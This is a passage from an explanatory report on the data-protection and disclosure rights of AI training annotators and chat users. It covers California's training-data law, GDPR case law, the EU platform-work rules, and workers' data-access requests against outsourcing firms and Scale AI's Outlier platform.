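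OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists users and "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of data, which is clearer about annotators than OpenAI's EU summary. But it doesn't describe the types of labels or give any numbers for human feedback. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies any specific dataset in its California disclosure. Since the law requires only a "high-level summary", it isn't clear that they have to.

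xAI is trying to have the Californian law struck down. It sued in December 2025, calling its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

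In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling either way would leave the constitutional claims open.

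Contributors would lose little information if xAI won, because the disclosures contain so little about them. The court's reasoning could matter more, because if courts decide that a state can't demand even a general description of datasets, a future law requiring vendors' names or the number of annotators would probably fail too. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

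### Should developers name contributors?

A click takes seconds and carries little expression, so a developer can reasonably refuse to call it authorship but still acknowledge the labour. Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project, asked volunteers to sort galaxies by shape, which took a few clicks per image. Its researchers acknowledged more than 100,000 volunteers individually on a web page. An AI developer could do the same for anyone who gave, say, ten hours of work. A plain list of the names of Mercor's 30,000 contractors would take up less than a megabyte.

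Many annotators may not want their names on such a page. Some have another employer who disapproves of side jobs, and others may not want people to know that they review violent or sexual material. The worker surveys described earlier give no figure for how many would accept public credit. At the end of each project, a vendor could ask annotators whether they want to be listed by name, by pseudonym or not at all, and list no name by default. Annotators could also change their minds later if the list is online rather than printed.

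Publishing names can also expose people to harassment. An annotator who judged whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election could attract threats from people who dislike the chatbot's answer. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing contributors' names without linking them to particular judgments. That works for a list of thousands, but if a project had only three Basque speakers, a reader could guess who judged the Basque answers. For small or politically sensitive projects, a private certificate is safer. Mercor already issues similar signed letters, and the contributor decides who sees them.

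A pseudonym protects a contributor less well if they use it on several projects, because readers learn a little more about them from each new list of credits. But it lets them build a public record of work without giving their legal name, and a vendor can privately confirm to a future employer that the pseudonym is theirs.

If a developer has overruled the people it names in a model report, printing their names can also worsen the laundering of responsibility that Coyne warns about. The entry should therefore describe the work they did, for example "compared 200 answers on food safety, March 2026", and the developer should show people the wording before they agree to it.

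## Is a rating personal data, and which legal rights follow?

A contributor who has signed away every right in a rating may still be entitled to a copy of it, because data protection law covers information about people regardless of who owns it. Many annotators are not guaranteed a minimum wage because they are classed as contractors, but a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that data protection rights in principle protect all workers, however the law classifies them.

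In the EU, the rights depend on whether the rating is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A click by K-7712, the annotator in the earlier example, is therefore personal data only if it relates to K-7712 and someone can find out who K-7712 is.

### An exam script and a failed bank

The leading ruling on whether opinions are personal data is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), from the EU's Court of Justice. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and asked the institute that set the exam for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said wasn't personal data.

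The court disagreed. Personal data can include opinions and assessments, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers showed what he knew, and the examiner's comments recorded a judgment of him that could affect his career. The comments also related to the examiner, since the same information can be the personal data of two people. An annotator who grades a model's answers is in the same position as the examiner, except that the answers come from software instead of a person.

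The court's ruling contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which collects information independent of the person answering. A vendor could use this passage to argue that comparing two answers about rice is much more like answering a survey than sitting an exam.

That argument became weaker in September 2025, when the CJEU decided EDPS v SRB (summarised in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks for the EU, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, according to the full judgment on the legal database Lexploria. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data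 Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

The court decided three points that matter for feedback:

- A personal opinion is "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds it, so a regulator doesn't have to analyse its purpose or effect as well.
- Coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and not personal for one that doesn't.
- An organisation must tell people who may receive their data when it collects it, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone.

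The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, and the court interprets the two alike.

### One click at two companies

The click is almost certainly personal data when the vendor holds it. The vendor can match K-7712's code to a name, so it knows who made every click. Whether the click relates to K-7712 is a slightly harder question. In the SRB case, nobody disputed that the comments expressed personal views. A vendor could dispute that a click expresses one, especially if K-7712 was applying a detailed rulebook that left no room for opinion. But if the vendor also uses clicks to check K-7712's work and decide on pay or suspension, the clicks relate to K-7712 through their purpose and effect, which is enough under *Nowak*.

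The vendor then sends the developer the record with the code but no name. Under the SRB ruling, the click may stop being personal data in the developer's hands if the developer can't undo the coding or identify K-7712 by other means, such as comparing the record with other data. The court disregards means of identification that the law forbids or that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, a law firm's comment on the ruling, describes this approach as a departure from the earlier assumption that coded data is personal whenever anyone holds the key.

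A developer that buys a finished dataset can probably meet these conditions, but one that runs the project itself may not. If its engineers discuss the task with annotators in a shared chat channel, they may know who K-7712 is. A contractual right to inspect the vendor's list of workers could also make K-7712 identifiable, because the court considers legal means of getting the missing information. And a developer that dictates the task may be the controller of the vendor's records, including names, even if it never opens them. The court has held in other cases that a company can be a controller without access to the data. Developers therefore have a legal reason to limit their involvement with annotators.

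The duty to name recipients conflicts with the secrecy described earlier. A vendor may list only categories of recipient, such as "AI developers", when it collects the data. But in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a person who makes an access request (a formal demand for a copy of their data) can normally learn the recipients' actual names. K-7712 might therefore be able to learn the client's name from the vendor, even though some contracts forbid annotators to look for it. A vendor could reply that the client receives only coded clicks, which aren't personal data when the client holds them. The court rejected a similar argument about the duty to inform people when their data is collected, but it hasn't settled the point for access requests.

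### Consent, contract and legitimate interests

A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and the rights people have over that data depend on which ground the company chooses. These are the grounds most relevant to feedback.

| Ground | When a company can use it | Can the person stop the use? | Right to a portable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person has a real choice and knows what they are agreeing to | Yes, by withdrawing at any time, without a reason | Yes |
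| Contract | It needs the data to carry out its agreement with the person | No, unless the use goes beyond what the contract needs | Yes |
| Legitimate interests | It needs the data for a lawful aim that the person's interests don't override | Yes, by objecting, but the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons | No |

Consent gives contributors the most control, but it is a weak legal ground for paid work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has said since 2020 that employees can rarely consent freely, because refusing may have consequences for them. The same reasoning applies to freelance annotators who depend on one vendor. In the SRB ruling, the court also said that valid consent depends on whether the person received the information they were entitled to, including about the data's recipients. It is hard to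 see how an annotator can validly consent to sharing data with a client if the vendor conceals the client's identity and even its type of business.

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If a developer trains a reward model on K-7712's click in March and K-7712 withdraws consent in June, the March training remains lawful. The developer then has to stop using the record, and usually has to delete it if there is no other legal ground for keeping it.

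Vendors can more easily rely on contract. They can't pay K-7712 without recording the work, and delivering the judgments is the purpose of the agreement. But this ground doesn't cover everything in the terms, because the court requires the use to be objectively indispensable to the contract. Reusing the clicks years later for a different client's product would be difficult to defend on this ground. So would most training on chats, since a company can answer a user's question without training its next model on the chat.

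The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests, which Google uses for ordinary Gemini chats in Europe. A company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for it, and weigh that interest against the effect on people. Someone who objects must give reasons relating to their own situation, whereas users can turn off the training switches in chat products without giving a reason.

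The right of access applies whichever ground the company chooses. *Nowak* suggests some limits on what an annotator would get. The court held that Nowak's rights didn't extend to the exam questions, and a vendor could argue the same about the prompt and the two model answers. Without them, K-7712 would receive something like a column of As and Bs. But the court has since ruled that a copy must be intelligible, which may mean supplying the surrounding text.

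The right to correct errors wouldn't let K-7712 change a rating because they had changed their mind, either. Nowak couldn't use it to improve his wrong answers, because they accurately showed what he had known at the time. K-7712 could use it if the software had swapped answers A and B or stored someone else's clicks under K-7712's code.

*Nowak* gives raters more support on deletion. The court thought a candidate might be able to have a script destroyed once the exam was over and nobody could challenge the result. By analogy, a vendor would struggle to justify keeping K-7712's name attached to old clicks once it had paid for the work and the time for disputes had passed. But it could comply by removing the name and code instead of deleting the clicks.

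### An annotator and a chat user

Suppose that K-7712 and the tenant who rated an answer in a chat containing their tenancy agreement both live in Ireland. K-7712 works for a vendor that relies on contract as its legal basis for processing personal data, while the tenant's chat company relies on legitimate interests. Both people now regret having given feedback.

| Request | K-7712, to the vendor | The tenant, to the chat company |
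|---|---|---|
| Withdraw consent | Nothing to withdraw | Nothing to withdraw |
| Object to training | No right to object where the contract requires the use | Yes, with reasons; the company may argue that its own are stronger |
| See the data | Clicks, comments and quality scores | The conversation and rating |
| Have it deleted | Once the vendor no longer needs it for the contract or a legal claim | If the objection succeeds, or the company no longer needs it |
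| Take it elsewhere | What K-7712 entered, but not the vendor's scores | No |

The tenant is in a stronger position because the company that holds their account also trains the model. K-7712 has to go through a vendor that may already have delivered the clicks. If the developer holds personal data about K-7712 and relies on legitimate interests to process it, K-7712 can object to the developer directly, but first has to find out who the developer is.

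De-linking weakens both positions. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can no longer tell whose record it has doesn't need to collect more data to find out. If the person supplies information that identifies the record, their rights apply again. K-7712 could do this by quoting their code, if the vendor told them what it was. The tenant could quote a distinctive sentence from the tenancy agreement.

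The tenancy agreement presumably also names the landlord, who never used the app. *Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) describes guidance from the French data protection authority, which treats annotating personal data as data processing. People whose information is shown to annotators can therefore ask what happened to it. The landlord also has rights over that conversation, but is unlikely to learn that it exists.

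### When the model itself contains personal data

Rights over a stored record don't automatically extend to a model trained on it. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The opinion isn't binding law, but national authorities are likely to follow it.

According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model's parameters. The other is that the model could reveal such data in its answers, whether or not the user intended it. Developers have to document why they think the risks are that low, for example with the results of attacks they tried on their own model.

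A chat model that can output the tenant's address would fail this test. A reward model trained on K-7712's click would probably pass, at least for K-7712, because nothing in its training text identified that person. Asking the model about rice won't reveal that K-7712 preferred answer A.

The opinion then covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. Suppose a court finds that the developer had no valid ground for using the tenant's chats.

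- If the model still contains personal data and the same developer uses it, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company deploys such a model, that company should have made an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. The more risk the deployment poses to people, the more thorough this check should be.
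- If the developer made the model anonymous before using it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't affect its later use. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users type in.

In every case, the authority can still punish the unlawful training itself. It can impose a fine or order the developer to delete the data or, where proportionate, the whole model.

Annotators' judgments may have shaped a model more than any single web page did, but they leave hardly any trace in it that would count as personal data. An annotator whose data a developer used unlawfully could complain about the training, but might have no GDPR claim over the finished model. A later section covers whether engineers could remove the annotator's influence anyway.

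### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Three of the amendments would affect contributors, and none had become law by early December 2026.

The Commission wanted to write into the GDPR that data is personal only for those who can identify the person, as the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore explains. The SRB ruling already points that way, so the change would have mattered less for feedback data than it might seem. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the change. Its position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

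A second proposal, the Commission's Article 88c, would make it easier to use personal data for AI by clarifying when companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. A paper from the Council of the EU lists "an unconditional right to object" among the article's safeguards. The member states opposed adding the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but had changed their minds by October.

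In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb argues that the new text, now called Article 88bis, creates a presumption that AI companies' interests override people's rights. It also says that the Council's version merely refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, which would apply anyway. If so, chat users would lose some of the protection the Commission had offered, because under the existing right they must give reasons and the company can refuse. noyb's claim that companies could use data with "virtually no restrictions" is probably too strong, since the GDPR's other duties would remain. But the article would give developers less reason to ask for consent, because they could rely on legitimate interests instead.

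The dispute over access requests matters most to annotators. The Commission wants companies to be able to refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The German employers' confederation BDA supports a change, and complains in *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026) that employees make "strategic" requests covering years of material and that smaller firms can't cope with them.

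The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung study argues that such requests are often legitimate. For example, an employee in a dispute over unpaid hours may need the employer's digital records of when they worked. An annotator who wants proof of unpaid training time is in the same situation. At present, a person's motive doesn't matter. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could demand dental records even if the aim was to sue the dentist. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep most of that protection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion, a refusal should require abusive intent, not merely a purpose other than data protection.

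The Council backs simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, which leaves room for either approach. In November, Turki (2026) reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. When the Council announced its mandate, the European Parliament still had to agree its own position. Once it does, the two have to negotiate a common text.

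### California's privacy law and orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest, and since January 2023 it has covered employees, job applicants and independent contractors as well as customers. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26 million, and protects only California residents.

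Under California's privacy law, an annotator in Los Angeles can ask a large vendor for a copy of their data, or to correct or delete it, and the vendor may not retaliate against them for asking. The law defines personal information to include anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person. That should cover a click stored under K-7712's code as long as the vendor holds the list of names. Since 2025 the law has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which is close to the EDPB's view.

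But the exceptions are wide. A business can refuse deletion if it needs the data to perform its contract with the person, or for internal uses that the person would reasonably expect. It also doesn't need a legal ground before using the data, so there is no general right to object to training. Californians can tell a business not to sell their personal information. It is uncertain whether this would stop a vendor from delivering paid judgments to a developer, because the vendor could argue that it works on the developer's behalf or that the coded records no longer identify anyone.

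The most drastic American remedy is an order to delete the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, agreed to a similar order in 2023 after the FTC accused it of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent.

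These orders apply to the model itself, and no one has to show that it contains personal data. They would fit a case against a chat company that promised not to train on opted-out conversations and did so anyway. They fit annotators' cases less well, because a vendor whose contract permits every use has broken no promise. None of the three orders involved a large language model, and destroying one worth billions of dollars over a small share of its data would be much harder to justify.

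Individuals can't demand such an order. They can only complain to the FTC and hope it acts. The agency may also be less inclined to act than before. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation.

### Annotators in Kenya, India and the Philippines

Many annotators live in countries with their own data protection laws. Kenya's 2019 act resembles the GDPR and includes rights to see data, to object to its use and to have false or misleading data deleted. The Philippines has granted similar rights since 2012, along with data portability. Its law exempts some data about residents of other countries that is sent there for processing, but this exemption concerns the material Filipino annotators handle, not records about the annotators. India's 2023 act is weaker for workers. It lets employers use personal data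 for employment purposes without consent, and its right of access mainly covers data that people provided voluntarily or by consent. The government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties.

The GDPR can also help people outside Europe, because it applies to companies established in the EU wherever the people in their records live. A Kenyan who works for Toloka, a Dutch vendor, may therefore have the same rights as a colleague in Amsterdam. A Kenyan who does the same work for an American vendor with no European establishment probably has only Kenyan law to rely on.

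### Rules written for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who get work through digital platforms more protection than the GDPR does. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, annotators generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private vendor.

The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to platforms based outside the EU if people do the work inside it. A vendor such as Outlier seems to fit the definition if it uses automated systems to monitor annotators or make decisions about them. The chapter on data also protects self-employed people. Platforms may not collect a worker's personal data while they aren't working or offering to work, or process their private conversations, including those with other workers. A human must make any decision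 to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

Workers can also take with them the data their work generates in a platform's automated systems, including ratings and reviews. "Ratings" here mainly means the scores customers give workers, but the wording may also cover an annotator's own judgments. The directive doesn't give annotators credit, ownership or a say in which models a developer trains.

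Its other advance is to extend some of the rights to workers' representatives, whereas the GDPR mostly relies on individuals, as Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) point out in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*. They studied enforcement in ten EU countries and found few workplace cases, most of them about familiar matters such as video surveillance and company email. They also cite an OECD survey in which 69% of employers said their management algorithms didn't process workers' personal data, which is hard to believe given how broadly the law defines it. An annotator may therefore have a good legal claim against a vendor that has never considered that it might face one. The next section looks at what has happened when workers made such claims.

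The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, decided in 2025 to work towards a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The draft included safeguards for workers' personal data and a duty to explain automated systems that affect their working conditions. The convention could eventually help annotators in countries the EU directive doesn't reach. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could not give any annotator an enforceable right before 2027.

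## What happens when annotators use their data rights?

Workers have tested these rights against data vendors in two recent cases. In the first, five content moderators asked two outsourcing firms for copies of their data and got some of it. In the second, four freelancers asked Scale AI for theirs and, according to the privacy group noyb, never got an answer.

### Five requests from Kenya and Nigeria

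*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case. The two lead researchers worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss organisation that helps people use their data rights, and with the African Content Moderators Union. Five union members co-wrote the paper. Of the workers who sent data requests, three were in Kenya and had worked for Teleperformance, and two were in Nigeria and had worked for Sama. Above all, they wanted copies of their contracts and confidentiality agreements, which the companies had never given them, even in some cases where they had signed the documents.

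European law could apply to these workers through their employers' offices in the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, which is based in San Francisco, has offices in the Netherlands. Tighanimine and colleagues also argue that the GDPR applies whenever personal data flows into or out of the EU. The text of the law is narrower. It covers processing that is connected with the activities of an EU establishment or concerns people in the EU. Under that text, the case against Teleperformance was stronger, because Sama could have argued that its Dutch offices had nothing to do with African staff files.

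Both companies at first refused, saying that Kenyan law applied. This was an odd reason to withhold everything, because Kenya's data protection act also includes a right of access. When the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, both gave at least partial answers. This suggests that companies may give way when someone invokes the GDPR, but no court or regulator ruled on whether these two had to.

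The workers and researchers went through six steps:

1. Each worker searched the former employer's website for its privacy policy, its data protection officer and the procedure for making a request.
2. The workers recorded what happened at each stage and wrote tutorials for colleagues who might want to do the same.
3. Each worker listed the data they knew the company had collected during a normal working day.
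4. With PersonalData.IO's data protection officer, they drafted a request for each person. They first asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then asked for specific categories.
5. When a company withheld something, they sent up to three follow-up requests, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights.
6. Each worker went through the files alone with a sociologist and chose what to share. The sociologist anonymised those files and compared their clauses in tables, which the group then checked against its own experience.

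Making a request was easy at Sama, where workers could email the data protection officer. Teleperformance required an online form with fixed options, which didn't let people request access and a portable copy together. It replied from a no-reply address. At one point the company sent a worker a new procedure with a broken link, and the worker had to go back to the original form. Tighanimine and colleagues think few people without legal support would have persisted.

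A company normally has one month to answer an access request, and can take two more if the request is complex. The exchanges ran from November 2024 to March 2025 because neither company supplied everything it was asked for. The escalation in the fifth step produced more information for only one person, at Sama.

### What the companies sent

Workers who had sent identical requests to the same company received different files.

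| Worker | Former employer | Main documents received | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter, data collection form, retention policy | Job description |
| W2 | Teleperformance | Data collection form, retention policy | Any contract |
| W3 | Teleperformance | Contract, offer letter, data collection form | Job description |
| W4 | Sama | Contract, confidentiality agreement, background checks | Payslips and a performance rating |
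| W5 | Sama | Contract, confidentiality agreement, training records, salary review | Fewer background checks than W4 |

Teleperformance also sent its three former employees a link to their payslips. Two of them no longer had their login details and couldn't recover them. The third logged in but couldn't download anything. Sama's files were much fuller and ranged from the original job application to performance at work. But W4's first copy of the confidentiality agreement was missing a page that contained eight of the 17 clauses. Sama supplied the complete version after a second request.

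Teleperformance told W1 that it had their employment data on file because Kenyan law required it to keep such data for five years. It told W2 that it had deleted appraisals, attendance records, security camera footage and browsing history, among other things, because it does so once a former employee has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. These explanations are hard to reconcile unless the company treats the two kinds of record differently. Either way, a worker who waits a year or two before asking may find that the most detailed records no longer exist.

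Tighanimine and colleagues call the missing contract for W2 a breach of the GDPR. It may be one, but the right of access covers personal data and doesn't always entitle people to whole documents. A regulator would first ask whether Teleperformance still had the contract.

### What the contracts revealed

The job titles in the Teleperformance documents were variants of "customer service representative". W1 was told at hiring that the work would be translation from their own language, but ended up moderating content and training new moderators. The only description of tasks in the Sama files came from W5. It mentioned "reports of potentially abusive content" but did not include the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material. If consent requires knowing the task and its risks, workers could not have given it on the basis of these documents.

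Other terms left the workers with little security. Teleperformance set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and could ask for more. It gave W3 a three-month contract. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for a single week, then extended it by three months. W1 earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $230. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. W5's salary review recorded a performance rating of 0 alongside a pay rise of 1,400 shillings, so even a worker who obtains her rating may not learn how the company measured her performance.

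Sama's confidentiality agreement, like Moonvalley's for annotators, lasts for five years after the job ends. It covers information about employees and the company's operations in general, which could include a worker's own hours and tasks. Sama can also ask a court to order a worker to stop speaking. The recovered documents could serve as evidence in a dispute over pay or dismissal, but a worker who shows them to the wrong person might face a claim for breaking the agreement, so Tighanimine and colleagues advise getting legal help first.

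The audit covered only five people at two companies, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their work and had expert support, so it can't show how vendors usually respond. All five were content moderators, and none of the recovered documents concerned rating a chatbot's answers. But the right of access doesn't depend on the job, so preference raters could use the same method wherever the GDPR covers their vendor.

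### The complaints against Outlier

The second case involves workers in Europe and a company outside it. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb went to four regulators because Scale AI, according to the complaints, has no main base in the EU. A company with such a base deals mostly with the authority in that country. Without one, each authority can investigate separately, and they may reach different conclusions.

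The complaints draw on *Surveillance at scale*, a report that the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published on 15 October. The two groups interviewed 35 people and analysed the platform's software. According to IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), they identified 16 tools that Outlier used to monitor workers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts the figure from the complaints at up to 19 trackers. The two counts may cover different things, since companies also use some of these tools to check identities or fix faults.

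noyb makes three main allegations:

- **Tracking.** Third-party trackers, including those of TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, received identifiers, internet addresses and details of the pages workers had open. Some tools recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned back into a video of the whole work session.
- **Identity checks.** Workers had to send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification company Persona. They had to repeat the checks without being told why, and noyb argues that this broke EU rules on biometric data.
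- **Access requests.** Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none received an answer.

The third allegation should be the easiest to test, because Scale AI either replied or it didn't. Even the most recent of these requests was nearly five months old when noyb filed the complaints, and the law allows at most three months for a reply. Scale AI might still argue that a request went to the wrong address or that it couldn't confirm who had sent it.

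The tracking allegation is awkward for a company that forbids its workers to name its customers. If it is true, Facebook's tracker received information about what workers were doing as they did it, and Facebook's owner, Meta, competes with some of Scale AI's other customers. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, in a statement that Rijo quotes.

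IrpiMedia reports that data also went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these transfers may have a less troubling explanation, because people can't test a model without sending their prompts to whoever runs it. The researchers object that workers didn't receive adequate information about the transfers or validly consent to them.

noyb wants the authorities to fine Scale AI and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. IrpiMedia describes batches of tasks that many workers can see at once, so that people compete to click first and earn nothing while they wait. The researchers say an automated system assigns work using data on how people perform and behave. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows just over seven minutes per task for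 someone who never sleeps. Workers told the researchers that tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes, so the bonus presumably applied to much shorter ones.

### Scale AI's reply

According to Rijo, Scale AI told the technology news site The Register that the report's claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. The company told Reuters that checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and make sure people are paid correctly, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). It added that contributors turn on the screen-recording tool themselves.

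Outlier's published policies support part of this reply. Its March 2026 privacy policy names Persona and discloses that the company may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. Under a separate notice on screen monitoring, dated 19 August 2026, the tool captures the screen about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. The captures can include private messages or other browser tabs. The company normally deletes still images after seven days and video after 90. According to the notice, this tool doesn't record keystrokes, but that statement doesn't cover the third-party trackers in noyb's complaints.

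Scale AI told journalists that contributors agree to its practices, but in the notice it gives legitimate interests, not consent, as its legal basis under the GDPR for screen monitoring. The two positions are compatible if the company means that contributors accepted its terms. But accepting the terms wouldn't by itself make the monitoring lawful, because the company would still have to show that its interest in preventing fraud outweighs the intrusion. Contributors who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier, but can't do paid work on the projects that require it.

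Preventing fraud justifies some of these practices better than others. A vendor that pays strangers to do expert work needs to know that the person who passed the test is the person doing the tasks. A face check can help with that, but an advertising tracker seems much less likely to. EU rules on cookies and similar tools also generally require consent for trackers that a service doesn't strictly need, whatever legal ground the company has under the GDPR.

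No regulator had ruled on the complaints by 3 November, when Popular AI reviewed them. Four authorities now have to establish what the trackers sent, to whom, and what workers knew about it.

### Did anyone recover their judgments?

No worker in either case has yet received a copy of the judgments they made. The African moderators recovered contracts, background checks and performance records, all of which were data about them as employees. Nothing in the published results suggests that either company sent them a list of the posts they reviewed or the decisions they made. The Outlier workers asked for copies of their data, which could include their ratings, but according to noyb they received nothing.

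Scale AI's reply suggests that it would resist handing over ratings. The company told Reuters that it neither sells contributors' personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. Yet Outlier's business is selling contributors' judgments to customers who train models on them, so Scale AI presumably doesn't count those judgments as personal data, at least once it has removed the names. The EU court's ruling on opinions in the SRB case makes that position hard to defend for the copies Scale AI keeps alongside workers' accounts. The four authorities may not need to decide the point, because the complaints focus on surveillance and the lack of any reply.

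The session recordings could also link judgments to annotators. Suppose a tracker on a vendor's site had recorded K-7712, the annotator in the earlier example, reading the two answers about rice and clicking on A. Anyone who replayed the session could see the choice. Even if the vendor removed K-7712's name before delivering the judgment to the developer, a tracking company could still hold a second copy linked to K-7712's device, so removing the name would do little for K-7712's privacy. This would depend on the settings, because some recording tools mask the text on a page.

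An annotator who wants a copy of their judgments could adapt the African moderators' method. K-7712 would ask the vendor specifically for each choice and comment, the prompt and answers it referred to, the quality scores and the names of the companies that received them. K-7712 would also ask for the contributor code, in case they need to quote it to the developer. The moderators' third step, in which each person lists the data they know the company collects, is especially useful because Outlier forbids contributors to keep their own records of a project.

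Even a complete answer would only give the workers a copy of their data. Neither group of workers is reported to have asked a company to delete their judgments, stop training on them or remove their effect from a model.

### Organising across companies

Both cases depended on organisations. W2's missing contract stood out because W3, who had worked for the same company, received one. A person who makes a request alone can't make that comparison. The GDPR also allows a non-profit such as noyb to bring a complaint on a worker's behalf, so the worker doesn't have to pay for a lawyer or be named publicly. noyb removed the workers' names from the versions it published.

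Several groups now try to represent data workers more permanently, with different priorities.

| Organisation | Consent, credit and data | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| African Content Moderators Union | Honest descriptions of the work; recognition as professionals; access to contracts and other records | Partial files for five workers, plus a request template and tutorials |
| Data Labelers Association, Kenya | Mainly pay, contracts and mental health support | An organisation specifically for annotators, which newer groups cite as a model |
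| Data Workers United | Visibility and recognition; pay, protection and respect | Launched in late 2026; too new to have won anything from a company |

The African Content Moderators Union has used data rights most directly. Its members want to know what a job involves before they accept it, which is a demand for informed consent even if they don't use the term. Moderators have also sued Meta in Kenya over conditions at its contractors, and in September 2024 the country's Court of Appeal allowed the cases to go ahead. Tighanimine and colleagues write that organising is difficult because workers on short contracts can lose their jobs if they complain, and outsourcing firms have less public reputation to protect than the technology companies that hire them.

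Data Workers United is trying to connect such groups across countries. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people joined its first online meeting in late November. Its members include data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Berlin group Superrr support it, with money from a philanthropic network founded by eBay creator Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Over the next two years it plans to offer training and help with labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

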